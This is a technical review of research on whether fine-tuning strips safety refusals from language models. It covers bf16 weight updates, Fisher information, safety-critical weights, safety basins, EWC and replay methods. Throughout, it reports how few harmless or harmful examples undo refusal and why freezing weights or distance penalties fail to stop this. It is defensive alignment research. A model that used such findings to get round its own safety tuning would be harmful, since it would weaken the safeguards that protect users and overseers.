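Zhu and colleagues rotated these matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and, in one of those layers, also reordered the attention heads (parallel units within the layer). They then trained both the altered and original models with reinforcement learning and compared which weights changed. The overlap fell to about chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

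This is good evidence that the pattern depends on the individual weights of the starting model, since the rotated model computed exactly the same outputs. It doesn't show that sensitivity is the cause. The rotation also changes which weights are small (in the example, a weight of 0 became 0.06), so the overlap would disappear even if rounding had caused it. Repeating the experiment with fp32 files and comparing which weights moved furthest would separate the two explanations.

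### Weight size

When training keeps no fp32 copy of the weights, a weight's size helps predict whether it will move. According to *What a Weight Update Buys*, rounding keeps weights larger than roughly 256 to 512 times the learning rate from ever moving.

At a learning rate of 0.000005, that range runs from 0.00128 to 0.00256. The gaps between bf16 numbers double at each power of two, so the exact cut-off is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Just above it, half a gap is 0.0000076, so rounding erases a step of 0.000005. Just below it, half a gap is 0.0000038, so rounding enlarges the same step to a full gap of 0.0000076. So a weight of 0.01 stays frozen, while a weight of 0.001 can move.

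*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) applies a similar rule to a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the paper predicts that bf16 will freeze 35% of these weights in Qwen3-1.7B and 77% in SmolLM2-1.7B. Halving the rate raises the figure for Qwen3-1.7B to 63%. The rule has exceptions because Adam's steps depend on past gradients and can exceed the learning rate. It also doesn't apply to plain gradient descent, where the size of a step depends on the gradient.

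The rule fails when training keeps an fp32 copy, because large weights then move along with the rest. Adam's steps don't depend on a weight's size, so there is no obvious reason for large weights to move less. Size still helps predict which changes will be visible after the developer saves the model in bf16. In the bell-curve calculation for the query matrix, ranking the weights from smallest to largest would score about 0.80, compared with about 0.67 for copying an earlier run.

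A weight's layer is a weak predictor, since Wu and colleagues found that changes were concentrated in the middle layers, while Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly. The clearest pattern by type of weight, which both groups found, is that the weights of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers, almost never change. Rounding may also explain this pattern. Many of these weights are close to 1, where bf16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.002 to 0.004. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight would need thousands of steps in the same direction to change by that much.

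Aguilar also tested whether freezing large weights is useful in itself. After the models learned 150 invented facts, Aguilar measured how well they had retained old abilities by their lowest score on three multiple-choice tests. Training used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates survive on average, and only the weights Aguilar chose stayed frozen.

Freezing the large weights improved retention by 4.3 percentage points over full fine-tuning, but freezing the same number of random weights worked about as well. The difference between the two was +0.9 points with a standard error of 1.8, or −1.7 with a standard error of 1.4 when the attention layers were also frozen. Aguilar chose which weights could move, so this test can't show whether a weight's size predicts its movement. But it suggests that the weights bf16 happens to freeze are no more worth protecting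 than any others.

### Fisher information

There is a mathematical reason to expect Fisher information to predict where gradients are large. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, start from the fact that a weight's expected gradient is the average of a product. The first factor is the training signal, which in reinforcement learning is how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average for its prompt. The second is how fast the log probability of that answer rises as the weight increases. The weight's diagonal Fisher entry, F_i, is the average square of the second factor, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

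|g_i| ≤ s√F_i

where g_i is the expected gradient and s the root mean square of the signal. If a model earns a reward of 1 on half its answers to every prompt and 0 on the rest, s is 0.5. A weight with F_i = 0.0001 then has an expected gradient of at most 0.005. A large F_i allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base before reinforcement learning on maths problems. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the weights in the top 1% by gradient; chance would give 1%. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher value gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. The Fisher values came from the model's own answers to training prompts, so a forecaster would need some of the customer's prompts but not the correct answers.

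This is the strongest result for any of these predictors, but it concerns gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the total change in a weight also depends on gradient noise, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Adam's rescaling, for example, removes much of the difference between weights with large and small gradients.

*What a Weight Update Buys* compares Fisher information with weight changes using magnitude alignment. To calculate this measure, multiply each weight's squared change by its diagonal Fisher entry and add up the results. Then divide by the sum expected if the total squared change in each matrix were spread evenly over its weights. Suppose a matrix has two weights with Fisher entries of 9 and 1, and squared changes of 1.5 and 0.5. The sum is 14, and an even spread would give 10, so the alignment is 1.4. A value of 1 means that the changes aren't concentrated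 in weights with high Fisher entries.

The alignment was 1.2–1.3 for SFT. It was between 1.0 and 1.6 for every reinforcement learning stage except one, where it was 2.0. It varied more across the five DPO stages: 0.8 for Zephyr, 1.3 for OLMo-2, 2.2 for Tülu-3, and 3.6 and 5.3 for two versions of Olmo-3.

The high DPO values are partly due to how the weights are stored. Setting more of the small changes in the Tülu-3 model to zero, which increased the share of zeros from 76% to 92%, raised its alignment from 2.2 to 5.3. Training without an fp32 copy of the weights also raised alignment, to about 6 to 14 at the lowest learning rate tested, while the same runs with a copy stayed below 1.4. Only small weights could move in the runs without a copy, and those weights evidently had higher Fisher values than average.

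Storage isn't the whole explanation, because two reruns of the OLMo-2 stage also had an alignment of 1.27 in fp32. That value appeared with the developers' version of the DPO loss and a batch size of 128, but the standard loss gave values of about 1.

When alignment is near 1, Fisher information does little to predict which weights will change. For example, if the most sensitive 1% of a matrix's weights held half of its total diagonal Fisher information, an alignment of 1.3 would mean that they received about 1.6% of the squared change, little more than the 1% they would get if the change were spread evenly. Fisher information can therefore predict the largest gradients well but the weight changes poorly. However, the alignment measure ignores differences between matrices and uses Fisher values from general text, so values from the customer's own prompts might predict the changes better.

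These results also count against Zhu and colleagues' explanation that reinforcement learning steers changes away from sensitive weights. If it did, the alignment should be clearly below 1, but it wasn't in any of the nine reinforcement learning stages.

Fisher information is better at identifying which weights hurt performance on old tasks when changed. In Aguilar's main experiment, with the attention layers frozen, also freezing the 35% of feed-forward weights with the highest Fisher values kept accuracy on old tasks at 51%, compared with 43% when random weights were frozen instead.

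### What a prior that varies by weight would need

If a prior gave each weight its own width, the learning rate and number of steps would set the overall scale, and each matrix would need its own adjustment. The prior would also need each weight's starting value and the number format to predict which values will differ in the released file. It could account for the customer's task only by using a sample of their data, for example to compute gradients or Fisher values.

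A weight's size, the learning rate and the file format can affect which saved weights change more than the task does. For example, if training keeps an fp32 copy, the developer saves the result in bf16, and the prior gives every weight's change the same bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.00002, the saved value has a 70% chance of changing for a weight of 0.002 and a 0.2% chance for a weight of 0.02. If the learning rate and the changes are both ten times larger, the chances are 97% and 76%. If the developer saves the model in fp32, both weights will almost certainly differ from their starting values. This prior could be used to correctly identify many of the changed values in a released file without any information about what the model was learning.

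Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, added the same trained LoRA update to two released versions of a 120-billion-parameter model and found that the storage format affected which weights changed. In the bf16 version, the update was large enough to change only 2.6% of the weights it applied to. The other version stores some of those weights in 4 bits, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

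## Is safety stored in a small set of weights?

Counting the safety weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged can predict refusal only if refusal depends on particular weights that someone can identify beforehand, and survives as long as those weights stay the same. The evidence for the first condition is mixed, and most of the evidence is against the second.

### The 3% result

Much of the interest in safety weights goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The paper scored weights separately for their importance to refusals and to ordinary instructions. It counted a weight as critical to safety if refusal depended on it and general ability mostly didn't. About 3% of the weights were critical in this sense, or roughly 200 million in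 the smaller model. About 2.5% of the directions in the weight matrices, of the kind a singular value decomposition gives, were also critical.

The 3% excludes, by definition, any weight that refusal shares with general ability. There are probably many of these, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud, for example, before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues found that the weights with the highest safety scores were also important for ordinary tasks. The 3% result therefore shows that refusal depends on a small set of fairly specialised weights, but not that it depends only on them.

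### Do different harmful requests lead to the same weights?

If the safety weights are a fixed part of the model, researchers should find similar weights whichever harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four published methods, which look for safety in single weights, neurons, LoRA matrices or whole layers. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. Their measure extends Jaccard overlap to ten regions by dividing the number of weights in all ten by the number in at least one.

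The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, although one method scored only 0.01 on one model. The overlap fell when Li and colleagues excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, one method's overlap dropped from 0.29 to 0.18. They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region.

That conclusion is a little too harsh, because an overlap across ten regions falls quickly even when the regions largely agree. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten regions and 20 appear in no other. Together the regions cover 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights, so the overlap is 80/280, or 0.29. The overlap would be the same if only about 31 of each region's weights appeared in all ten regions and the rest each appeared in nine. Ten random regions, each containing 1% of the model, would have practically no weights in common.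 The methods evidently find something real, but exactly which weights they include depends on the requests.

Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. For one method on a Llama 3 model, adding the dataset from a different source last cut the overlap by 23.7%, while adding one of the other nine last cut it by 3.3%. When each dataset contained requests about a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the regions found by scoring individual weights overlapped more for topics with similar meanings. Anyone predicting how many safety weights survive fine-tuning would therefore need to specify which harms they mean.

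Safety is also hard to locate in specific layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a short run of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Li and colleagues found consistent signs of such layers across their ten datasets but couldn't reproduce the second stage of the method, which is supposed to identify the exact layers.

### Does safety have its own directions?

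Safety may be stored in a subspace rather than in single weights. A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few chosen directions, and here each direction involves many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. They tested the strongest directions of the weight change that turned each base model into a chat model, and the strongest directions of a change produced by safety tuning alone.

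Researchers fine-tuned models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers, then measured how much of each weight change's squared length lay inside a candidate safety subspace. The subspace contained the same share of both changes, although a true safety subspace should contain more of the harmful one. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions included. The part of a weight change inside the subspace did affect behaviour more than an equally long part in random directions, but this was true of maths ability as well as harmfulness.

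Next, they trained on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and tried to filter the harm out of the weight change. In Qwen2.5-3B, discarding half of the directions preserved about a third of the gain in maths accuracy and about 40% of the rise in harmfulness, so the filter removed at least as large a share of the maths gain as of the added harm.

A third test compared the strongest directions of different weight changes. In the ordinary chat models, the greatest overlap was between maths training and harmful training. Their shared starting model may partly explain this, but it can't explain the result for the models with dedicated safety tuning, where the greatest overlap was between maths training and the safety tuning itself. In neither case did alignment and harmful training overlap most, although one would expect them to share any safety directions because they push refusal in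 opposite ways.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text. They found that the strongest activation directions for two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts, and concluded that safety is entangled with general learning.

These tests mainly concern strong directions, so they could miss a weak one that matters for safety. Suppose activations vary widely along 100 directions, and harmful and harmless prompts differ only in their average position along one of them. The subspaces for the two kinds of prompt would be nearly identical, but that one direction could still separate the prompts. The results are evidence against a safety subspace that dominates the weight changes, but not against a narrow safety signal.

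### What happens when the safety weights stay put?

Wei and colleagues tested the second condition by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
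| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The smallest frozen set was three times as large as the 3% in the headline result. With 100 training examples, freezing two-thirds of the model lowered attack success by only 5 points, which could be chance given how few test requests there were. Freezing clearly helped only with 10 training examples. Some of that benefit may not depend on which weights were frozen, because freezing two-thirds of a model's weights limits how much it can change. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would settle this.

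These runs should have been the best case for the sparse forecast. The earlier overlap calculation predicted that 80% of the safety weights would stay unchanged, and in these runs all the highest-scoring safety weights did.

Wei and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by Lee and others, suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. To see how this could work, suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero. The safety weights add 2 to the score of a harmful request and nothing to that of a harmless one. The rest of the model subtracts 1 from both, so harmful requests score 1 and harmless ones −1. Fine-tuning on harmless examples rewards answering, and the data contain no harmful requests to limit the effect. If the rest of the model now subtracts 3, harmful requests score −1 and the model answers them, even though the safety weights still add 2.

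Training can also re-establish refusal outside the neurons first identified as critical, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) showed in *Addition by Subtraction*. Targeting whole layers seems no more reliable than targeting neurons. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in six models that freezing the layers where they had located refusal didn't preserve it, although it could help when only a few harmful examples had entered the training data by accident.

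Other groups report that freezing safety-critical weights preserves safety. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models kept their safety while adapting to new tasks when certain safety-critical components were frozen. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protecting such weights limited the loss of safety to 1% over 1,000 steps of instruction fine-tuning.

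These findings can all be true, since they involve different models, training data and ways of choosing the weights. A loss of 1% is also less impressive if the same training would have destroyed little safety without protection. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, for instance, training on maths problems left refusal mostly intact even with no weights frozen. But a forecast needs a rule that holds for unseen data, and "the safety weights didn't change, so the model will still refuse" failed on 50 ordinary Alpaca examples.

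### One hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues examined how quickly refusals disappear during fine-tuning when no weights are frozen. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as released and in two versions with extra safety tuning, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version for 25 steps on 100 harmless Alpaca examples.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
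|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

Both extra-tuned Llama versions had a perfect safety score before fine-tuning, but their attack success rates differed by 26 points afterwards, so a safety test on the source model couldn't have predicted the difference. More safety tuning didn't reliably help; the versions with 256 extra examples ended up worse than the released models. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so small differences mean little.

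LoRA delayed the damage. Attack success in the three Llama versions was between 2.4% and 24.5% with 100 examples, and rose to between 31.2% and 58.8% with 5,000.

To test whether refusal is unusually fragile, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the released models on two other skills and then trained them on the same 100 examples. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Scores for recalling news articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen. This is a fairer comparison than MMLU alone because these skills, like refusal, had been added to the models recently.

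The contrast is convincing for Qwen but less so for Llama, where general damage was larger than it appears from the raw scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The Llama version with 10,000 safety examples fell from 38 points above guessing to 22, losing about two-fifths of that margin, while the Qwen versions lost a tenth or less. Some of Llama's missing refusals may therefore be part of a broader decline.

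Guo and colleagues think safety tuning is fragile because it mainly connects representations of harmful content, which the model learned during pretraining, to a refusal at the output. In their account, fine-tuning breaks this connection but leaves the representations in place. They support this partly with Fisher measurements, in which sensitivity for refusals is concentrated in a few directions.

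They also applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the safety-tuned Llama model, words that begin a refusal overtook words that begin a compliant answer in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal words still rose, but the compliant words rose earlier and further. This matches the scoring example, where the safety weights keep contributing but something else outweighs them.

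Another of their experiments gives little evidence about where in the model the damage occurred. They copied the final layer's activations from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the failure. But the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

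Refusals were also easy to restore. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to 0%. Even without further training, starting each answer with a fixed apology reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Both results are consistent with the model still being able to detect harmful requests, but the evidence is indirect, because a model that refused every request would also have low attack success.

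### Harmfulness stays readable

Cao and colleagues tested directly whether that recognition survives. They studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, 120 made with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning. For each original model, they fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

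At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in at least 99.87% of pairs in every version, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

However, a few tokens later, at the end of the input and just before the model starts its answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank more in the versions with weakened refusal. It fell to a median of 38% of its original size in those 84 versions, compared with 87% in the other 54. Within each model, every version with weakened refusal lost more separation than every version without it.

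One of their examples is a request for tools that collect email addresses, scored on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the score at the request's last token rose from 0.84 to 0.90, but the score just before the answer fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. For a request about stealing personal information, the scores stayed high at both positions, and the fine-tuned model still refused.

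This supports the idea that the models fail between recognising harm and acting on it. But in five of the eight models, the loss of separation was already visible halfway through the network, so the failure may not be confined to the last layers, where Guo and colleagues place it.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections and may differ in style. On requests from new sources, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a probe shows what information the activations contain, not what the model uses. They also note that harmfulness can be read from base models, before any safety tuning. Finding it after fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that the safety tuning survived. It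 may only mean that fine-tuning left some knowledge from pretraining intact.

### Why unchanged safety weights don't guarantee refusal

Freezing a safety weight doesn't necessarily preserve its effect, because fine-tuning can still change the activation it multiplies. If a safety weight of 0.5 receives an activation of 4, it contributes 2. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that the activation falls to 1, the same weight contributes only 0.5. Changes to later layers can also reduce the influence of that contribution or outweigh it with a stronger signal toward answering.

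Activations can also change without losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In the versions with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request had moved by a median of about half the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The probes still separated the two groups as well as before, because the movement mostly preserved the difference between them. The number of safety weights that survive fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to safety, whether many survive or few.

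The localisation results have more modest uses. They identify weights that a model's refusals currently depend on, so severe damage to those weights is a reason to test the model again. They may also show where safety training is most efficient. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, updating 1% of the weights for 100 steps cut the attack success rate of models without safety tuning by more than half.

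Activations could also give an early warning during fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues followed some runs step by step. In those that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer had halved after 25 of the 200 steps, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 points of an eventual 22. A customer could use this to stop a run early, but only after training had begun.

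## Does keeping the weights close to the safety-tuned model keep it safe?

Fine-tuning usually moves every weight slightly, so counting unchanged safety weights does little to predict whether safety tuning survives. Under the norm-bounded view, we would instead expect the model to keep refusing harmful requests if the norm of the overall deviation is small enough. This prediction works well for random changes to the weights, but much less well for the changes that training makes.

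### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They drew a random direction and scaled its part in each layer to have the same norm as that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its norm. After each step, they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers without a refusal phrase.

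Small changes to the weights left refusal intact, but beyond a certain distance, attack success rose almost as steeply as a step function. Peng, Chen and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights the safety basin. All four models had one, though the widths differed. Ability on general knowledge questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

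They also propose a score, VISAGE, to predict how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning. It is roughly the average share of harmful requests that the model refuses under random changes to its weights of up to half their norm. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. The model with the higher score did answer fewer harmful requests, but with only two models a guess would be right half the time, and both models had lost most of their refusals.

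The formula also excludes any point where the model answers every request, so it measures the basin's depth, not its width. If two models refused everything inside their basins and nothing outside, both would score 100, even if one basin were three times as wide. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Removing the default system prompt cut one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21 with no change to its weights.

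Peng, Chen and colleagues conclude that safety survives as long as fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But they located the basin's edge along a fine-tuning path by testing the models for safety, so being inside means little more than having passed the test. Measuring the basin along random directions can't replace that test because, as they point out, the path that training takes is nearly perpendicular to a randomly chosen direction.

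### How much more a real update does

A random weight change has little effect on a model's outputs for its length, because it is spread over billions of directions and most of them barely matter. *What a Weight Update Buys* compares real updates with random ones using a ratio called leverage, which is the effect of a real update on the model's outputs divided by the average effect of random changes of the same length. The paper approximates the effect as ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change and F is the Fisher matrix, including its off-diagonal entries, and averages it over about 51,000 tokens of web, chat, maths and code text.

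In the earlier model with two weights and Fisher entries of 100 and 1, a random change of length 0.1 has an average effect of ½ × 50.5 × 0.1², or about 0.25. Moving only the sensitive weight by 0.1 has an effect of 0.5, so this change has a leverage of about 2, the maximum for two weights. The maximum rises with the number of weights.

The effect of a weight change on the outputs grows with the square of its length. An update with leverage ρ therefore changes the outputs as much as a random change √ρ times as long. The table applies this rule to five released training stages. Its last column gives the distance at which each update would affect the outputs as much as a random change of 0.1.

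| Training stage | Relative displacement | Leverage | Random change with the same effect | Distance matching a random 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Olmo-3 Instruct | 0.16 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.042 |
| Reinforcement learning, Tülu-3 | 0.0007 | 621 | 0.018 | 0.0040 |
| DPO, Zephyr | 0.0014 | 378 | 0.027 | 0.0051 |
| DPO, Olmo-3 Instruct | 0.0009 | 6,165 | 0.069 | 0.0013 |
| DPO, Tülu-3 | 0.0008 | 22,570 | 0.13 | 0.0007 |

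Suppose a model's safety basin extends to 0.1 in random directions, and refusal fails once the outputs have changed as much as they do at the basin's edge. A limit of 0.1 on the length of the deviation would then be too loose for every stage in the table. A limit of 0.042 would suit the SFT stage but would let an update like Tülu-3's DPO go about 60 times too far. A limit of 0.0007 would be strict enough for all five stages, but it would stop the SFT stage after less than half a percent of the distance it moved.

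These figures are for general text, and leverage on harmful requests could be much higher or lower. The DPO stages were part of the developers' own training, so a large change in outputs doesn't mean the models became less safe. The calculation shows that moving the weights the same distance can change outputs by very different amounts, but it doesn't establish how far the weights can move before refusal weakens.

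Leverage also falls as training continues. In one SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it dropped from 267 to 35 while the displacement grew more than fivefold, from 0.00024 to 0.0013. The effect on outputs grew only about fourfold, whereas with constant leverage it would have grown 29-fold. Much of the gap between SFT and DPO in the table therefore reflects how far each stage moved the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, leverage at a displacement of 0.0005 was 804 for SFT and 647 for DPO, and at 0.003 it was 79 for SFT and 227 for DPO.

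The training recipe can change the leverage even when the method, model and distance are the same. At a displacement of 0.00084, leverage was about 1,490 for the released recipe for OLMo-2-1B's DPO stage and about 270 for a plain DPO recipe. The difference came mainly from the combination of loss function and batch size. By the square-root rule, a distance limit chosen for the plain recipe would be more than twice as large as it should be for the released one.

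### More harm at the same distance

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, most directly test whether distance from the safety-tuned weights predicts loss of safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples and added a penalty on the squared distance from those weights. A separate model then judged the trained model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that weren't in the training data.

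The distance was 0.90 after 60 steps and 0.88 after 600, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. An unpenalised run on 500 harmless film-review sentences moved the weights by more than 2, so training on harmless data can move them further.

These distances are tiny if they refer to the full weight matrices. Eight billion weights with a typical size of 0.02 have a norm of about 1,800, so a distance of 0.9 would be about 0.05% of the norm.

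The weights can keep moving while their distance from the source stays stable. The penalty resists only movement away from the source, so training can still move the model along the surface of a sphere, such as the one formed by all points at a distance of 0.9. Two points at distances of 0.90 and 0.88 from the source can be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.78 apart.

Lu and colleagues tested a hard case, since every training example rewarded a harmful answer. Their penalty was also soft, so the experiment doesn't show that a much tighter limit would fail. At zero distance the model is unchanged, so it is as safe as before. But the refusal rates of two models at nearly the same distance differed by 65 percentage points, so distance alone can't predict how often a model refuses.

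They found the same problem when they penalised changes in the activations of all layers. The average change stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

In another experiment, they trained a rank-1 LoRA with one of its two factors fixed at random values. Each of the eight random choices produced a model that answered more than 65% of harmful requests, although the weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. The result shows that blocking one harmful direction leaves many others open. Their conclusion that harmful directions are everywhere goes somewhat too far, because the other factor still had over a million trainable parameters across the model, which left many directions available to the optimiser.

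### Elastic weight consolidation

A plain distance penalty charges the same for moving any weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges more for weights that matter to an earlier task, here safety. To the loss on the user's data it adds

(λ/2)ΣF_i(θ_i − θ_i*)²

where θ_i is a weight during fine-tuning, θ_i* is its value in the safety-tuned model, F_i is its diagonal Fisher entry on the safety data, and λ sets the overall strength.

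Each term is a Gaussian penalty δ²/2τ² with standard deviation τ = 1/√(λF_i). With λ = 1, the prior's width is 0.1 for a weight with a Fisher entry of 100 and 1 for a weight with an entry of 1. EWC is therefore a norm-bounded prior with a different width for each weight. It also connects the penalty matrix P to Fisher information, which the safety claim requires.

That connection is incomplete because EWC drops the off-diagonal entries of F. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal entry of 1 and share an off-diagonal entry of 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 has an effect of 0.019, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 has an effect of 0.001. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 0.01 for either change.

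This omission is serious in real updates. *What a Weight Update Buys* compares each update with copies whose signs are randomised, which removes the contribution of the off-diagonal entries on average. On general text, the released SFT stages had about three times the effect that the diagonal entries alone would give, and the DPO stages had between about 490 and 9,800 times that effect. Raising λ can't correct this, because it also increases the penalty on combinations of changes that cancel out.

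### EWC against replay, distillation and merging

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested EWC and five other methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. They first safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems (GSM8K), film-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code.

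The methods differ in what they preserve. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples with the safe model's raw output scores, and penalises departures from those scores. Refresh Learning also mixes in safety examples and adds an unlearning step before each update. A-GEM uses stored safety examples to calculate which way safety training would push the weights, and removes the part of each update that pushes the opposite way. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It uses the user's own data to keep the model's last hidden state (the activations used to calculate the next token) close to the safe model's. MagMax merges models after training by keeping the largest change that any stage made to each weight.

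| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: accuracy | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
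| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The EWC penalty was too weak to preserve safety during maths training and strong enough to limit learning during code training. After maths training, the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. After code training it answered only 8.7%, but it passed fewer than half as many programming tests as the model trained without a penalty. The comparison has only one EWC result for each task, and a different λ might have given a better balance on either. A-GEM did far better on both tasks, with little or no loss of task performance.

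The three replay methods had an advantage over EWC because they used safety examples throughout fine-tuning, while EWC used safety data only to calculate F. LwF is the fairer comparison because it used no safety examples during fine-tuning. It still kept attack success below 5% on all three tasks, but it also had the lowest maths accuracy, so part of its safety may come from learning less.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the user data with harmful examples. Attack success after maths training was 76.7% with ordinary SFT, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. They report 2.7% for LwF, but that figure needs checking because five of the six LwF results in this test are identical to those from the clean data. With 20% harmful examples, attack success was 55.6% for LwF and 3.5% for DER.

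Replay made the model refuse harmless requests more often, which task accuracy doesn't measure. After the maths run with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary SFT and 3.0% for LwF.

### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

A distance limit might work better if it were strict only in dangerous directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights, and penalises the part of each update that is perpendicular to it. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior that is narrow in the perpendicular directions and flat along the alignment direction.

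They support this by measuring how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe. These distances appear to be relative to the model's own weights.

| Model | Width along the alignment direction | Width along a harmful fine-tuning direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 |

The safety basin is 13 to 67 times narrower in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The danger must come from particular directions perpendicular to the alignment direction, not from being perpendicular in itself. Random directions are also almost perpendicular to it, and the models in the basin experiments tolerated random changes well.

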